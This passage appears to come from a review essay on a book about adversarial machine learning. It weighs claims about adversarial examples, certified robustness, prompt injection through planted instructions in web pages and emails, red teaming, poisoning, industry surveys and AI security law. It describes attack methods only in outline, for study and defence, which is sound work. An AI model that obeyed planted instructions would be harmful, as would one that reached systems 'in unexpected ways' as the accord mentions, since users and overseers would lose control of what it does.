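Many changes much larger than this leave a picture recognisable. Siva Kumar and Anderson mention an experiment in which changing only the hue and saturation of images made a record-holding vision system misread 94% of them. The proof also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, and it doesn't protect against poisoned training data or theft of the model. Each guarantee in Cohen's tests had up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, far higher than 1 in 400 million.

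Certification is also slow. *RRISE* puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes each. This is improving, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying almost ten times as fast, using calculations on a simplified version of the model. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy at the largest radius tested from 29.2% to 81.0%. The paper calculates the radius by adding up the changes directly instead of squaring them first, so these figures aren't comparable with Cohen's.

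The proof doesn't refute the claim that every model has inputs that make it fail, because it covers only the neighbourhood of particular inputs. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, points out that every model with boundaries between classes has adversarial examples under the usual definition, because some input always lies just on the wrong side of a boundary. He lists this as a problem with the definition, since it makes the claim true of any useful classifier. The first of the book's three claims is therefore correct but of little use to a buyer. How large a change the attacker needs, and how hard that change is to find, matter more.

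### Language models and prompt injection

Both defences depend on a limit to what the attacker can change. Prompt injection has no obvious limit of this kind, because an attacker can plant any instructions in the web pages and emails that a language model reads.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers can fully fix prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), it compared the problem with the older one of SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved that by making databases treat whatever a visitor types purely as data. A language model has no such division, because it processes its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. The centre advised developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage they can do.

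Anderson had given similar advice on Afternoon Cyber Tea in 2023, when he told companies to think about which data a system should trust and what it may do automatically. He said these choices can matter as much as preventing a poisoning attack. If an attack succeeds, a model that can only summarise an email is much less dangerous than one that can also send money.

An attacker who keeps trying can break a model that resists most attacks. If a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance could be lower if the model resists the same trick every time, or higher if the attacker learns from failures.

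*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Siva Kumar and his Microsoft colleagues, supports the book's second claim, that an outsider with modest means can find the inputs that make a model fail. It reports that the team often didn't need gradients to break a system, and that simple handwritten prompts could be enough. The team were professionals testing their own company's products, so their success doesn't show what a complete beginner could do, but writing a prompt requires much less mathematics than designing Evtimov's stickers.

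In other systems, some inputs are much easier to attack than others. Evans and his colleagues altered 500 malicious PDF files to get them past malware detectors while keeping their harmful behaviour. One simple insertion was enough for 162 of them, while others needed complicated combinations of changes. Evans also describes an attack on image classifiers that used only a model's answers, without a substitute model. It took about 60,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image on average, but about 16,000 for the 20 easiest. An attacker who needs only one success can pick the easy targets, so the average overstates the difficulty.

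Physical attacks are less dependable than digital ones. Siva Kumar and Anderson themselves say that a patterned sweater meant to hide its wearer from object-recognition software generally doesn't work against real surveillance. Most of the published sticker attacks failed on production cars. The claim that every system can be attacked holds for many systems that accept text or files from the public, but it is much weaker for a car that sees the same sign many times as it drives past.

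### Would attackers use these methods?

Bruce Schneier, who wrote the book's foreword, had already made the best case against its emphasis in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay first published in 2020. He argues that most attackers will exploit flaws in ordinary software. Researchers were impressed by a 3D-printed turtle that a model classified as a gun, but someone who broke into the computer could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", and the software would not detect the change. A thief who could copy a model through thousands of careful queries might find it easier to hack the computer that stores it.

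He based this on the history of cryptography. Researchers found many weaknesses in ciphers, but real attackers mostly bypassed the mathematics because everything else was less secure. Schneier acknowledged that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks on their production models in the previous three years, but he expected such attacks to become less common as the science matured.

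Carlini is less sure that this history will repeat. In his slides, he asks whether the field is where cryptography was in the 1990s and answers "Maybe not". He compares it instead to cryptography before Claude Shannon, whose work in the 1940s gave cryptography its mathematical foundations. If he is right, the models could remain a weak point for a long time.

The book's low-skill examples are a more direct answer. The job applicant who hid "Harvard" in white text, the ivermectin group that used code words, and the Twitter accounts that added random characters didn't need to break into anything. They wanted a wrong decision about something they were submitting anyway, and the easiest way to get one was through the model's normal input. Schneier concedes part of this point when he says attacking a model through its intended use is much safer than hacking the network around it. His argument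 is stronger for attackers who want to steal the model itself or the money behind it.

Microsoft's 2025 paper supports both sides. It describes a traditional security flaw in an outdated video-processing component of an AI product, as well as the handwritten prompts. Siva Kumar's later talk on the same work, listed on Black Hat MEA's *Ram Shankar* page, covers traditional security problems, harmful content and newer risks such as persuasion.

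None of this establishes the third claim, that attacks on models are the most significant risk to AI systems now in use. The résumés and spam accounts show that such attacks are common, but not that they cause the most harm. Ranking the risks would require records that separate losses caused by attacks on models from those caused by stolen passwords, software flaws and AI that fails without an attacker.

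## What do the authors recommend, and what has been done?

Records like these are scarce, partly because companies have little reason to keep them. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that many security teams lack the expertise to notice an attack on a model, and that companies that do notice one rarely tell anybody. The report came out of a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Siva Kumar helped organise the workshop and was one of the report's 17 authors.

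The book attributes the neglect to economics. Companies make money from new features and none from protecting AI, according to McHale's notes (page 161). The book compares this to Windows, which has bugs because Microsoft is racing Apple to release features and can't stop to fix old ones, even though its programmers understand security (page 138). McHale also records that there are no repeatable, verifiable tests of a model's security (around page 135). Customers can't easily correct the neglect, because a buyer who can't tell a secure model from an insecure one has little reason to pay more for it. Regulation may not correct it either, because technology companies have more influence over the rules than the people AI will be used on, who lack the time and money to lobby (page 153).

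Microsoft's history suggests that a bad enough attack can change a company's incentives and interrupt the race to add features. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes how the CodeRed worm exploited a one-line error in the company's server software in 2001. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and it later built security checks into every stage of development. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. All eight authors worked at Microsoft, so this is the company's own account.

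### How prepared were companies?

The 2020 paper mainly reports a survey of 28 organisations. At each one, the researchers interviewed a developer in charge of building models and someone responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity.

Only three of the 28 organisations said they secured their machine learning systems. Twenty-two said they didn't, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction says 25 lacked the right tools, apparently counting the three government bodies as a "no". Five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried far more about malware and targeted phishing emails than about attacks on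 models, which the analyst said looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular toolkits for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, were already secure against these attacks.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Poisoning got 10 votes, model theft 6 and digital adversarial examples 2. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, the kind of attack that gave the book its title. The researchers suggest that this was because the organisations didn't make things like cars or drones. (The votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack.)

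The sample was small, included no startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also contained unusually many security-conscious organisations, which if anything strengthens the main finding. If cybersecurity firms weren't protecting their models, publishers and food processors probably weren't either. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, so they are weak evidence about companies today.

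*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial update. The researchers surveyed 12 professionals online, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects they had worked on. About two-thirds thought the main drawback of security measures would be lower model accuracy, which fits the book's argument about incentives.

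People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. That contrast is fragile because there were only 12 people, and one of the two tests for machine learning gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The same researchers gave 15 Carnegie Mellon students two hacking puzzles, one of which was to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified a cookie. Nine had previously learned about attacks on websites from such puzzles, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. Poisoning was the leading worry in both studies, but they can't show whether industry has improved since 2020, because one counted organisations and the other individuals.

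### The commission's warning

The book uses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to show that the problem had reached the top of the US government. Congress set up the commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, chaired it, and Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon official, ran its staff of more than 130.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021. The commissioners wrote that the threat of attacks against AI "is not hypothetical" and that, with rare exceptions, protecting AI systems had been "an afterthought". They wanted every government agency to work out how attackers could target its key AI systems, and called for better testing tools across the Defense Department and for dedicated red teams.

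Congress put more than 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act for 2021. (Siva Kumar and Anderson say the act authorised $740.5 million, which must be a slip for billion.) They complain, however, that very few agencies or companies had invested in securing AI. As one exception, the Pentagon's AI office asked industry in November 2022 for testing tools, including some that measure resistance to attack. Jane Pinelis, who ran AI testing at the Pentagon, told the authors she preferred the term "justified confidence" to "trustworthiness", because trust is hard to measure.

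### What the authors ask for

The book's first chapter repeats the commission's recommendations with approval. Siva Kumar and Anderson gave more practical advice in interviews. Siva Kumar also co-wrote two sets of recommendations, one in a 2023 report by Musser and colleagues and the other in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018), a paper for machine learning researchers.

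| Recommendation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Assume that attackers can compromise any model in a product | The book, page 124 |
| Run red teams and work out how attackers could target each system | The commission, with the book's support |
| Learn about the risk and keep up ordinary security hygiene | Anderson, on Afternoon Cyber Tea |
| Limit which data a system trusts and what it may do automatically | Anderson, same interview |
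| Automate simple tests of models | Anderson, same interview |
| Prepare an incident response team | Siva Kumar, same interview |
| Publish benchmarks and keep logs that allow an investigation | The 2018 law paper |
| Share information about attacks, and tell people when a model is used on them in a high-risk setting | The 2023 report |
| Fund security research, and provide government test beds or enable audits | The 2023 report |

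Anderson said that programmers have long had small automated checks for ordinary software, while even mature companies don't regularly run anything similar on their models. He had a commercial interest in saying this, but the 2020 survey supports his claim.

On Afternoon Cyber Tea, Siva Kumar described AI security as old wine in a new bottle for experienced defenders. Musser and colleagues broadly agree, and recommend extending existing security processes to AI instead of inventing separate ones. But they point out that fixing a flaw in an AI system may mean retraining the whole model, so companies are more likely to leave one online with a known weakness. They add that it is harder to decide what counts as an attack, since somebody who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may not be trying to fool it.

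### Does fooling a model count as hacking?

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing or damaging a computer without authorisation. Someone who intercepts a model during a download and alters it has fairly clearly broken this law, but putting a sticker on a road sign doesn't involve accessing a computer.

Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in 2018 that prosecutors might still have a case, because they could call the sticker a form of "code" that the attacker transmits to the car's computer and that damages it. The same argument could apply to the altered cheque, and the fraudster would probably face wire fraud charges too. The argument is weaker for Tay, because Microsoft had invited the public to talk to a chatbot that learned from conversation, and it is hard to say when a tweet became an attack.

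The 2018 paper also suggested that a company's terms of service could fill some of the gaps, since some courts had treated breaking them as exceeding authorised access. That route is probably narrower since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using information for a forbidden purpose.

Musser and colleagues advised against a new law on "AI hacking". They thought other laws probably covered malicious attacks already, and a new offence could easily be too broad. The book's definition of an adversary shows this risk, because it includes people in drag make-up and a job applicant who puts white text on a résumé. The 2018 paper mentions dissidents who might wear specially printed glasses to evade a government's face recognition.

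Model theft raises a different legal problem, because copyright protects the way a programmer wrote some code but not what the code does. A competitor who rebuilds a model from its answers will probably write different code, and so probably won't infringe. Trade secret law might help an owner who took reasonable precautions. A contract can forbid customers from copying the model, but it may not help against someone else who obtains the copy.

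It is also unclear who is liable when an attacker fools a model and someone gets hurt. In the 2018 paper's example, a drone maker takes a model from academic researchers, converts it to another toolkit and runs it on a commercial cloud service. If an adversarial example makes the drone crash into somebody, any of these parties might share the blame. American courts have generally not held software vendors liable for attacks on their products, and they have no accepted standard of careful machine learning practice for judging negligence. Five years later, Musser and colleagues still found almost no cybersecurity cases that courts had decided on the merits. But they thought the Federal Trade Commission could accuse a company of deception for advertising a model as robust despite foreseeable weaknesses.

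European law is moving faster on liability. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product and makes cybersecurity a factor in whether a product is defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

### What exists in late 2026

The most progress has been on the recommendations about sharing knowledge. The 2020 survey called for a catalogue of attacks on AI modelled on ATT&CK, a widely used list of hackers' techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. Siva Kumar founded such a catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, according to his USENIX biography. MITRE has since developed it into ATLAS, which any security team can consult for free but none has to use. Anderson co-wrote a taxonomy of attacks and defences, also voluntary, which the US standards agency, NIST, published in March 2025.

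Britain's code of practice on AI security, published by the government in January 2025, is also voluntary. Its 13 principles cover much of the basic security practice that Anderson recommends, beginning with making staff aware of the threats. Red teams have also become more common. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues could name only Facebook as having one for AI. By 2025, Microsoft's had tested 100 products. A single test before release isn't enough, because the work is "a continuous game of cat and mouse", as Siva Kumar puts it in a quotation on the Berkman Klein Center's page *An Inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*.

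Outside auditors are the newest development. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that followed in December:

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | December 2026 |
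| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Bring in basic internal rules for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee check that it is keeping its promises | January 2027 |

These promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord also addresses a somewhat different problem from the book's. The White House wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is about models that "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could check for that without testing whether an outsider can poison, fool or copy the model. Still, limiting what a model can access would also reduce the damage from a successful prompt injection, much as Anderson advised.

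The main binding rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems "shall be resilient" against outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

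Article 15 doesn't apply yet, because an amendment in July postponed it from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, so even then Article 15 won't directly cover the book's stop-sign example.

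Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Under Article 55, companies that make the most capable of these models must already test them against attacks and document the results. Of the binding duties now in force, this one comes closest to any of the recommendations.

### Can a law require robustness?

The obvious objection to Article 15 is that nobody knows how to comply with it. Even the best defended classifier of small photographs gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong, so if "resilient" meant that attacks must fail, no high-risk AI could legally be put on the market. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and a gap between the legal terms and those that machine learning researchers use.

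The reply is that a law can require companies to work on security and report honestly without requiring them to stop every attack. Article 15 requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which include detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them. Under Article 13, the provider must also tell customers what level of robustness and cybersecurity it has tested. A regulator can check whether a company attacked its own model, reported the results and had a plan for when something went wrong. Musser and colleagues wanted similar disclosure, including of the trade-offs designers had made between security and performance.

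This reply is convincing as long as the tests are good. Athalye and colleagues showed how easily designers can take the failure of a weak attack as proof that their defence works, and a company could make the same mistake in its compliance file. Much therefore depends on the technical standards that the EU's standardisation committee has still to publish. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows them will be presumed to have complied with the law. If technology companies have as much influence over those standards as the book says they have over legislation, they will help decide how their own systems are judged.
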